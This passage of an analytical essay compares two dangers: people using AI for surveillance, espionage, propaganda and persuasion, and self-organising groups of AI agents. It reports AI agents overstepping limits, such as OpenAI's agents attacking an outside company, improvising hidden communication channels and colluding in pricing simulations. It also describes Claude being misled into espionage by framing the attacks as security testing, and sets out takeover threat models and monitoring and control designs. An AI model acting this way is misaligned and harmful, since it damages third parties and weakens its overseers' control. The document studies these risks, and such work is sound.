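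The evidence about who was in command is unusually strong because it comes from the authorities' own documents. It is less clear how much AI contributed. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, reverse-engineered the app that officers used and found that it relied on simple rules, such as flagging anyone driving a car registered to someone else for investigation. Such a crude system was enough because the state had plenty of officers ready to question and detain the people flagged.

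Language models can find criticism that simple rules miss. In 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts, apparently meant to help a language model flag politically sensitive posts. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. The model's instructions also covered satire that uses stories from the past to criticise the present, most of which a list of forbidden words would miss. Nobody has established who built the system or whether anyone used it.

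### An espionage campaign with few people

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude models to spy on organisations in several countries. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built the software that gave Claude its tasks and misled the model by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

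Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, mainly to approve the next stage or decide which data to take. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents chose the target themselves.

If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, so people had to check its output. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

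Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic. The company could see the group's exchanges with Claude, but it also sells AI and had an interest in showing what its models can do. Several security researchers complained that it had published too few technical details for outsiders to check the account.

### Propaganda and influence operations

Propagandists have used AI mainly to write more. In September 2023 DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and had links to Russia, began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that the site's daily output then more than doubled. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones. The study did not measure whether the site changed anyone's vote.

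AI companies can sometimes learn about an operation from what its members ask their chatbots. In a threat report of February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. Some weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead with other tools. People ran the operation, and ChatGPT mainly helped with the paperwork. The user's documents described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts working against critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI's investigators found some matching posts online, but most had attracted little attention.

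The refusal did not stop the user, who could turn to other models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can also do harm by combining models that are each harmless on their own.

Threat reports are a biased sample of AI misuse. A company sees only its own users and decides which cases to publish. It can't see people who run freely downloadable models on their own computers, so the operations it catches may be the careless ones.

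Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI agents to take over the work of the staff as well (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They fear that a swarm could run many fake people who adapt to the communities they join and make an opinion seem widely shared. This could work even if no single message is very persuasive, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it.

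Andrea Baronchelli, one of Schroeder's co-authors, also worked on the experiment in which a few committed agents changed a convention among all the others. But that experiment used only AI agents, and people may be harder to sway. Schroeder and colleagues describe the threat from AI swarms as emerging and its ultimate impact as open. Nobody has yet shown that such a swarm decided an election.

### Persuasion in an experiment and in an election

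There is much better evidence that AI can change people's minds in a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

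The AI systems, which included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, moved opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group, more than any group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
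| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to do well. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily have been chance.

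The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell the two apart. A propagandist could therefore lie without becoming much less persuasive, at least within a single conversation.

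In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the 5 to 10 months since their conversations, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

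A political campaign would also struggle to get people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whereas a campaign would have to persuade strangers to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy. Suppose it managed this with 5% of voters and each conversation worked as well as in the study. The average opinion among all voters would move by about 0.6 points (0.05 × 12.9) immediately and by 0.1 points (0.05 × 1.9) months later. A shift of 0.6 points could matter in a very close election, but people who change their opinion about one policy may not change their vote, and the other side could use AI too. The study did not test repeated conversations, which might have a larger effect.

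Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to it, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a company would not need to recruit an audience. The study does not show that any company has used its models to gain influence in this way.

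### Can a supplier limit a government?

If AI companies decide what their models will do, they might also be able to restrain governments that use those models. Anthropic tried to do this in its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed.

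American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the defence department analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much cheaper to turn such data into profiles of millions of people.

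In February 2026 a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the American radio station WFMD. On paper, the Pentagon and its supplier largely agreed about what the military should not do, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could have a say in those limits.

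On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use an emergency law, the Defense Production Act, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department later designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

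Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and struck down one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on a supplier's actions, whatever its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks during military operations. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the one used for the other designation, required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies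 Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Some of the evidence before the appeals court was weak. Steptoe reports that the government pointed to Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. In the California case, the government relied on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency considered the refusals malicious or even negligent. The government also told the appeals court that Anthropic had said one potential operation would break its terms, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations.

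The surviving designation still binds defence contractors (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and it says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

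The case shows how weak a supplier's limits can be. Anthropic's ban was only a contract clause, which the company could not enforce technically. It also could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it would have relied on the department's honesty or a leak to learn of a breach. A model trained to refuse would not need anyone to watch it, but under the appeals court's ruling the government may treat the model's ability to refuse as a reason to exclude the supplier.

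A government can also turn to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says that its contracts with the department also ban mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. This suggests that the department will accept some limits of this kind. How much these limits restrain the department depends on their exact wording and on whether anyone outside it can check that it complies.

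Anthropic's refusal made the question public and forced the government to defend its position in court, which a private clause would not have done. But the dispute concerned what the department might do with Claude. Neither ruling rested on a finding that the military had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing.

### No known seizure of a state

No one is known to have used AI to seize control of a state. The officers who took power in Niger and Gabon in 2023, for example, relied on soldiers.

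Lesser political harm is often difficult to attribute to AI. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round. The court cited the opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. Romanian intelligence documents described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid promotion, but nobody has shown how many votes these changed or how much AI contributed. Investigators would need to know both which posts AI wrote and how people would have voted without them. AI's effect in Xinjiang is also hard to determine, because the authorities had already decided on mass detention and might have filled the camps using lists made without AI.

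A successful coup is hard to miss, so the lack of known cases is good evidence that nobody has yet carried one out with AI. Quieter abuses, such as selective tax investigations, are easier to keep secret, so a lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that nobody has used AI for them.

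## Which danger is greater?

Nobody has seized a state with AI, and no AI ecology has taken control of an economy, so we cannot compare the two dangers by counting past disasters. Probability estimates do not help much either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that a sound estimate needs either many similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so published figures are personal judgements and often differ by a factor of ten or more. It is more useful to list what each danger requires and check how much of it already exists.

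### What each danger still lacks

For an AI ecology to disempower people, the systems would need enough combined ability, and their actions would have to push in roughly the same direction, whether or not they shared a plan. They would also need computing power, money and electricity that people did not cut off, and every attempt to stop them would have to fail. To disempower others with AI, a person would need access to suitable systems, the intention to use them this way, and a way around people who refused to help, and courts, rivals and voters would have to fail to stop that person.

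| Danger | Condition | How far it holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI ecology | Collective capability | Groups of agents can break into company networks. Nothing suggests that they could run a country. |
| AI ecology | A common direction | Copies of one company's model have worked together for days. The evidence for agents with different owners comes mostly from simulations. |
| AI ecology | Resources that people do not cut off | This is the weakest condition. OpenAI's swarm depended on runs that the company was paying for. |
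| AI ecology | Failed countermeasures | OpenAI missed warnings for weeks, but it had the power to stop its agents. |
| People using AI | Access | Cheap models are good enough for surveillance and propaganda. Nobody can yet buy robots that replace an army. |
| People using AI | Intent | Many governments and criminals already have it. |
| People using AI | A way around human refusal | This is the weakest condition. Police and soldiers are still people, although surveillance helps a ruler find the unreliable ones. |
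| People using AI | Failed checks | Courts and elections no longer restrain the rulers of some countries. In others they still do. |

More of the conditions already hold for the human danger than for the danger from AI groups, and a ruler does not need all of them in full. AI can make an existing dictatorship harsher long before it can help anyone create a new one. The authorities in Xinjiang, for example, had plenty of officers willing to detain people, so they could use a crude system without replacing anyone.

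The conditions still missing for one danger may be met sooner than those for the other, though. A self-organised group could get computing power by breaking into other people's computers, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into one of the company's own research clusters. The group would also need a model that it could copy. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, states that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. Replacing soldiers, by contrast, requires machines that can cope with a hostile city for weeks. Agents might therefore obtain their own computing power and models before rulers can replace soldiers with machines. But keeping control of stolen computers for years while their owners search for intruders would be much harder than breaking into them.

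### Why people may be the greater danger for now

People have wanted power over other people throughout history, whereas a self-organising group of AI systems would have to acquire a common aim. This is the simplest reason to worry more about people while AI remains below human level.

Another reason is that AI strengthens whoever directs it. As the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), an AI system that tried to take control would face people who had AI of their own. They distinguish systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or winning a chess game, from systems that plan for years, as the head of a company must. They accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but argue that people would lose control only if such systems were also far more useful than short-term AI in several important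 fields. Otherwise, people with short-term AI could compete with them.

Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term AI would have such an advantage, because the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. Complex weather models beat simple ones for a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead. They expect the same in business and politics. They cite test scores from the Swedish army, in which men who later ran large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored 1.2 above. If intelligence alone decided who led well, the leaders should have come from the top of the range. They therefore expect a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to be able to compete with one run entirely by AI.

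Barak and Edelman's other reason was that they expected developers to train systems on short tasks, because a system would rarely reach a reward given only at the end of a long one. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system will reach the reward in 37% of attempts at a task of 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰), but in only about one in 23,000 attempts at a task of 1,000 steps. They argued that a system that learns to do well at each task separately has no reason to accept a poor result on one task for the sake of later ones.

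This second reason now looks weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked on joint projects for days, and some gave up their own chance of passing a test to help the others. The episode was an imperfect test of the argument, because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings and many of those that gave up their chance thought they had already failed. Even so, it gives little support to the assumption that AI will pursue only short-term aims. The argument about prediction fits the evidence better. The same agents were good at finding security flaws but spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist.

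Barak and Edelman's argument is reassuring about people as a whole, but not about any particular group of them. If AI mainly strengthens those who direct it, a ruler who controls a police force gains more from it than a dissident does. Barak and Edelman accept that repressive governments will use AI for surveillance, but their essay does not cover that risk. Their argument also does not rule out gradual disempowerment, because automated firms could crowd people out of an economy without planning years ahead.

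Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophe from AI that acts against its users' wishes far less important than inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, because these come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They call the catastrophe "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. Early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because they were unsure of its course, and further measurements settled the question. Research might similarly show that the feared kind of AI cannot arise.

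They also expect companies to remove dangerous systems early out of ordinary business sense. A company that sends a robot to fetch paperclips will switch it off if it steals them, and will never give it more important work. Companies have many ways to keep control without approving every action. They can audit a system, restrict what it can reach, or install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set limit.

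The July incident is some evidence against this view. OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company during a test, before anyone had trusted them with important work, and staff had not stopped the test after an alert two weeks earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since outperformed champion debaters and professional fundraisers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but participants in the donation experiment could lose at most £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people could give £20 to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The new results make their prediction less plausible but do not refute it.

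Their ranking also has a large gap because the essay excludes military AI, which has its own dynamics and relies on classified capabilities. The essay therefore does not cover the robot soldiers that the worst AI-enabled coup scenarios depend on, and it may understate the danger from people using AI, which it already ranks first.

### Harm without an author

Police can watch and punish someone who plans a coup, and the fear of punishment may discourage others. That fear can't prevent a flash crash, because nobody plans one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have neglected dangers of this kind because they usually study one AI system at a time.

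Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market. The paper then lists seven factors that can lead to these failures.

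| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they deceive one another or miss a deal that would help both. | Two negotiating agents each hide what their owners would accept. |
| Network effects | A change in a few agents alters the whole group. | One committed agent in 50 changes a convention among all the others. |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour. | OpenAI's training reinforced the habit of improvising communication channels. |
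| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop. | Trading programs deepened the flash crash of 2010. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats that nobody can call off. | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could not act. |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. | OpenAI's agents devised joint projects that no human had requested. |
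| Multi-agent security | Contact between agents creates new ways to attack them. | Coding agents gave away a secret token to get help from a forum. |

In one experiment, AI agents each behaved correctly and still caused harm together. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules that told drivers to move left. Each would have passed a test against its own rules, but when an ambulance came up behind the two simulated cars on a two-lane road, they blocked it in 31 of 40 trials. Two copies without the special training blocked it in only two of 40.

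In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no developer that ran security tests on groups of leading models. A model that passes its tests alone may still contribute to harm when it runs alongside other models. Giving each model good goals does not solve this problem, because two agents that faithfully serve their owners can still damage each other, or everyone else, if the owners' interests conflict.

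The law has similar trouble. A court usually holds people liable for an accident if they failed to take reasonable care. If neither an agent's developer nor its user could have expected the harm, perhaps neither is liable. When several agents are involved, it may also be unclear how to divide the blame. Hammond and colleagues add that people in groups tend to leave problems to someone else, and that the same could happen when many systems share a decision.

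Their report called the emergence of dangerous groups of advanced agents speculative, and they knew of no clear case. The events of July 2026 are such a case, or close to one, so their argument is stronger now. But those agents all belonged to one company, which a court could fine and a regulator could inspect. Harm for which no one is clearly responsible is a more serious problem when agents have thousands of different owners, but there is less evidence that such agents form dangerous groups. Deterrence is also unreliable against people, since it works less well on a head of state who controls the courts than on criminals and companies.

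### If the sub-human stage is short

A third group of writers would regard the comparison as a distraction. If AI soon surpasses people at almost everything, a single superhuman system could become more dangerous than a dictator with cameras or a swarm of unreliable agents. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* gives a version of this case with four premises:

1. It will be possible to build AI that can disempower humanity by 2100.
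2. If it is possible, competition will lead someone to build it.
3. Giving AI the goals its designers intend is difficult, and many groups may try, so someone will build powerful AI with the wrong goals.
4. Disempowering humanity would help such AI achieve a wide range of goals, so it would do so.

The best evidence for a short sub-human stage comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Seven more doublings would raise Claude Mythos Preview's task length of 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, or a working year. That would take about 20 months at the faster rate and just over four years at the slower one.

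That is an extrapolation, and METR warns that its tests are unreliable above 16 hours. The tests also consist largely of software work, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 expected a much slower change. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The survey's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also warned that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

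Even if AI remains sub-human only briefly, that stage could have lasting effects. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) points out that it may be important to get through a period well even if more radical changes follow soon. A leader who used surveillance to remove opponents in 2027 would be in charge of the country when stronger AI arrived. Agents that had hidden themselves in an AI company's systems might affect how the company built their successors. Even someone who thinks superhuman AI is the main danger therefore has reason to care about both earlier dangers.

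### What experts say

Surveys of experts cannot settle which danger is greater, because few include a question that distinguishes the two. The answers also depend on who replies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey from 2012 to 2014 approached 550 people. Respondents in more speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. People who found the subject silly may not have replied.

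In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety or governance what kind of catastrophe they expected, and 75 replied. The scenarios in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) included takeover by a superintelligence, the two kinds of failure that Christiano described in 2019, war, and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed widely about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

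The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but its design shows why the two dangers are hard to compare. Its write-up says that the scenarios were not fully separate and advises treating the results only as signposts. One question combined harm from using AI too much with harm from using it too little. The war and misuse scenarios would both count as human-directed, and Christiano's account of institutions pursuing what is easy to measure is close to the danger from an AI ecology. However, no scenario described many sub-human agents organising themselves.

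AI Impacts, a research group, has run larger surveys, including one in 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others, chosen at random, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The difference suggests that the wording strongly affects the answers.

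The phrase "human species" is also a problem because a worldwide dictatorship might not count, just as it does not count as disenfranchisement in Bales's sense. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a fair defence of the survey, but because no mechanism was specified, we cannot tell from the figures whether researchers blame people or machines.

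AI Impacts also asked how much concern various developments deserved over the next 30 years, and 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. This is the clearest evidence that many AI researchers take seriously the danger of people using AI to disempower others, but AI Impacts did not ask a matching question about groups of weaker systems acting together. The survey took place almost three years before OpenAI's agents organised themselves.

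### How bad, and for how long?

A less likely danger can deserve more attention if its results would be worse. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares rule by a person or small group with rule by AI. He leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad, but calls his essay a rough research note.

Davidson first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. He expects the average AI to behave better than the average person by human moral standards, because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest. Developers can also watch AI systems far more closely than a society watches its members.

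Neither an average person nor an average AI would take over the world. If an AI seized power, its training must have gone badly wrong. People also know less about the possible values of future AI than about human values, so an AI that went wrong could have very strange values. Davidson, however, thinks its training might have failed in only one respect, so that the AI learned decent values but did not learn to leave people in control.

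A person who seized power would probably be unusually selfish, and might be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks AI is less likely to be deliberately cruel. But some bad rulers harm people mainly to get or keep power, so they might behave better once secure and rich. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid disastrous blunders, though a human ruler could ask an AI how to avoid them.

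Davidson's main worry about his own argument is that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, which reward success more than kindness. A system trained this way might care about finishing projects and using resources well, and create a future with little that people value. OpenAI's agents fit this worry, because they showed no wish to hurt anyone, but harm to others rarely stopped them. A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that he and several others had already considered the question and decided that human rule would probably be better.

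Davidson's comparison does not fit an economy of automated firms very well, because such an economy might have no values. It would harm people by neglect, whereas a dictator is more likely to harm particular people on purpose.

How long the harm would last depends on what stands in the way of ending it.

| Case | What would make it hard to end | What would help to end it |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm on one company's computers | The company may not notice it. | The company can stop every run at once. |
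| A swarm on stolen computers around the world | Nobody has authority over all the machines, and hidden copies may survive. | Owners can repair their systems, and the agents may lose track of their aims. |
| A dictatorship that uses sub-human AI | The ruler watches for opposition and adapts to it. | Officials can still refuse orders, and rulers eventually die. |
| An economy that depends on automated firms | Shutting the firms down would cut off food, power and medicine. | Governments could change ownership and rules slowly, if they still wanted to. |

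Dictatorships have often softened or collapsed after a ruler's death. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after Franco died. Machines that kept enforcing a dead ruler's orders could prevent such changes, but sub-human systems could not yet enforce those orders without human help.

Of these four cases, the dictatorship looks like the most serious threat from AI below human level. It could last for decades, and it needs little technology beyond what governments can already buy. A swarm might do great damage in a week, but so far swarms have ended when their computing power ran out. The automated economy might be the hardest to reverse, but it requires AI that can replace people in nearly all work, or a patchwork AGI that can do so collectively. This ranking would change if agents learned to keep their own resources for long periods.

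### Cases that belong to both

Some of the most plausible disasters would involve both dangers. Bales describes a "polycrisis", in which several harms from AI make one another worse. He assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that change remains slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. Harm could still come from misuse, accidents and broad social changes such as unemployment. If *H* stands for the amount of harm, his claim about two harms A and B is that

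H(A and B together) > H(A alone) + H(B alone)

For example, AI-written disinformation might lead people to distrust official warnings. If a cyberattack then shut down hospitals, fewer people would follow instructions, and a government might use the disorder to justify mass surveillance. No single person or system would have caused the whole disaster. Bales argues only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on cases that go badly and leaves out benefits such as better defences against cyberattacks.

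A swarm that people launched could also stop following its orders. Suppose an intelligence agency sends thousands of agents to break into a rival country's networks. Some get impossible tasks, find one another and adopt one another's goals, as OpenAI's agents did. They attack a company in a friendly country because they think its servers hold useful information. The operation began as human-directed misuse, but nobody ordered the attack on the company.

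The agency would have supplied much of what a self-organised group usually lacks. It would have given the agents computing power and permission to attack, and removed many of the safeguards that a commercial product has. It would also have hidden the operation from outsiders who might have noticed the change. Once the agency discovered the problem, it could not easily ask them for help without admitting to the original attack.

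Officers with the authority to stop a system may also fail to do so. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to overrule the system, but they trusted it. In a swarm that makes thousands of decisions an hour, people would have even less time to consider each one.

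An unplanned outcome can also become a deliberate one when a few owners profit from it and let it continue. For example, the owners of pricing algorithms might find out that the algorithms have learned to collude. If they keep the money instead of changing the algorithms, they have chosen the result, even though they did not design it. They can then spend some of the profit on lobbying against any law that would stop the collusion.

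Such owners might not remain in control for long. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who worked with Kulveit on *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet they missed most of the new wealth. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. The first owners of an automated economy could similarly spend years defeating laws that might have restrained faster firms, then lose control of the economy to those firms.

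## Do safeguards against one danger make the other worse?

To stop a harmful swarm running on thousands of people's computers, a government would need to know who owned each agent and have a way to switch it off. A government that wanted to silence its critics would want the same two things. If power is spread widely instead, nobody may be able to stop a harmful swarm.

### Agent markets with gates

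Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, want agents to trade in controlled markets separated from the open internet. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and people would check important outputs, such as payments and code, before they took effect. The market has economic value only if its agents can affect the outside world, but agents might escape through any gateway. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a capable group of agents might manipulate the people checking its work, or send them more than they could read.

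Each agent would have an identifier that others could not forge, recorded in a central directory and tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Any agents it created would be tied to the same owner. This guards against one party pretending to be many. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers under many names and uses them to praise itself until it looks like a trusted business. If the directory shows that all the praise comes from one owner, other agents can ignore it.

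Circuit breakers would slow or stop the market when something looked wrong, such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group taking most of the computing power. They might first limit the speed of a few agents and, as a last resort, pause all non-essential activity until people had found the cause. A circuit breaker helped end the flash crash of 2010 by halting trading for five seconds, but in that case a single exchange could impose the halt.

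Tomašev and colleagues also want to charge agents for the harm they do to others, as some governments tax pollution. An agent that filled a shared database with material that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it would make everyone else's searches worse. A tiny charge on every exchange between agents could discourage floods of messages, though the right level would be hard to find. At one cent each, the roughly 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026 would have cost about $700, which a company running tens of thousands of agents would hardly notice. A charge high enough to stop those exchanges could also stop a lot of useful work.

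Monitoring software would look for stable clusters of agents that might signal a patchwork AGI. The market's operator could then isolate a cluster or cap its computing power. Similar limits would apply to owners, so that no company could gather too much power through its agents. Limiting owners works against both dangers, although somebody has to decide how much power a company may have.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers for pausing agents secret, because agents that knew them could stay just below the limit. But if nobody outside knows the triggers, an operator can pause a rival's agents and claim that they exceeded the limit.

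### Rules that agents can read

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on this work but rely more on public rules. They argue that neither training nor written instructions can guarantee good behaviour, because an agent may ignore an instruction when breaking it is to the agent's advantage. They propose a "governance graph", a published chart of the standings an agent can have and how it moves between them. An agent might go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and it can recover from each penalty by behaving well. One program monitors public evidence, such as records of agents' actions, and another applies the penalties the chart allows.

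The reasoning is simple. If an agent gains G by breaking a rule and the penalty is S, breaking the rule brings it G − S. It does better by obeying whenever

S > G

The agent need not share anyone's values. However, this assumes that the monitor catches every breach. If it catches only a fraction p of them, the average penalty is pS, and the condition becomes

S > G/p

If an agent gains $1,000 by breaking a rule and a monitor catches one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed $10,000 to deter it. The penalty must also matter to the agent. A threat of suspension would have meant little to the OpenAI agents that thought they had already failed.

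In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market. Two AI models each ran a firm and decided how much of each of two products to make. Such firms can earn more by each leaving one product to the other, because both then face less competition. The researchers scored each trial from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). They used six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and ran 90 trials under each set of rules.

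| Rules | Trials with severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| A written ban in the instructions | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

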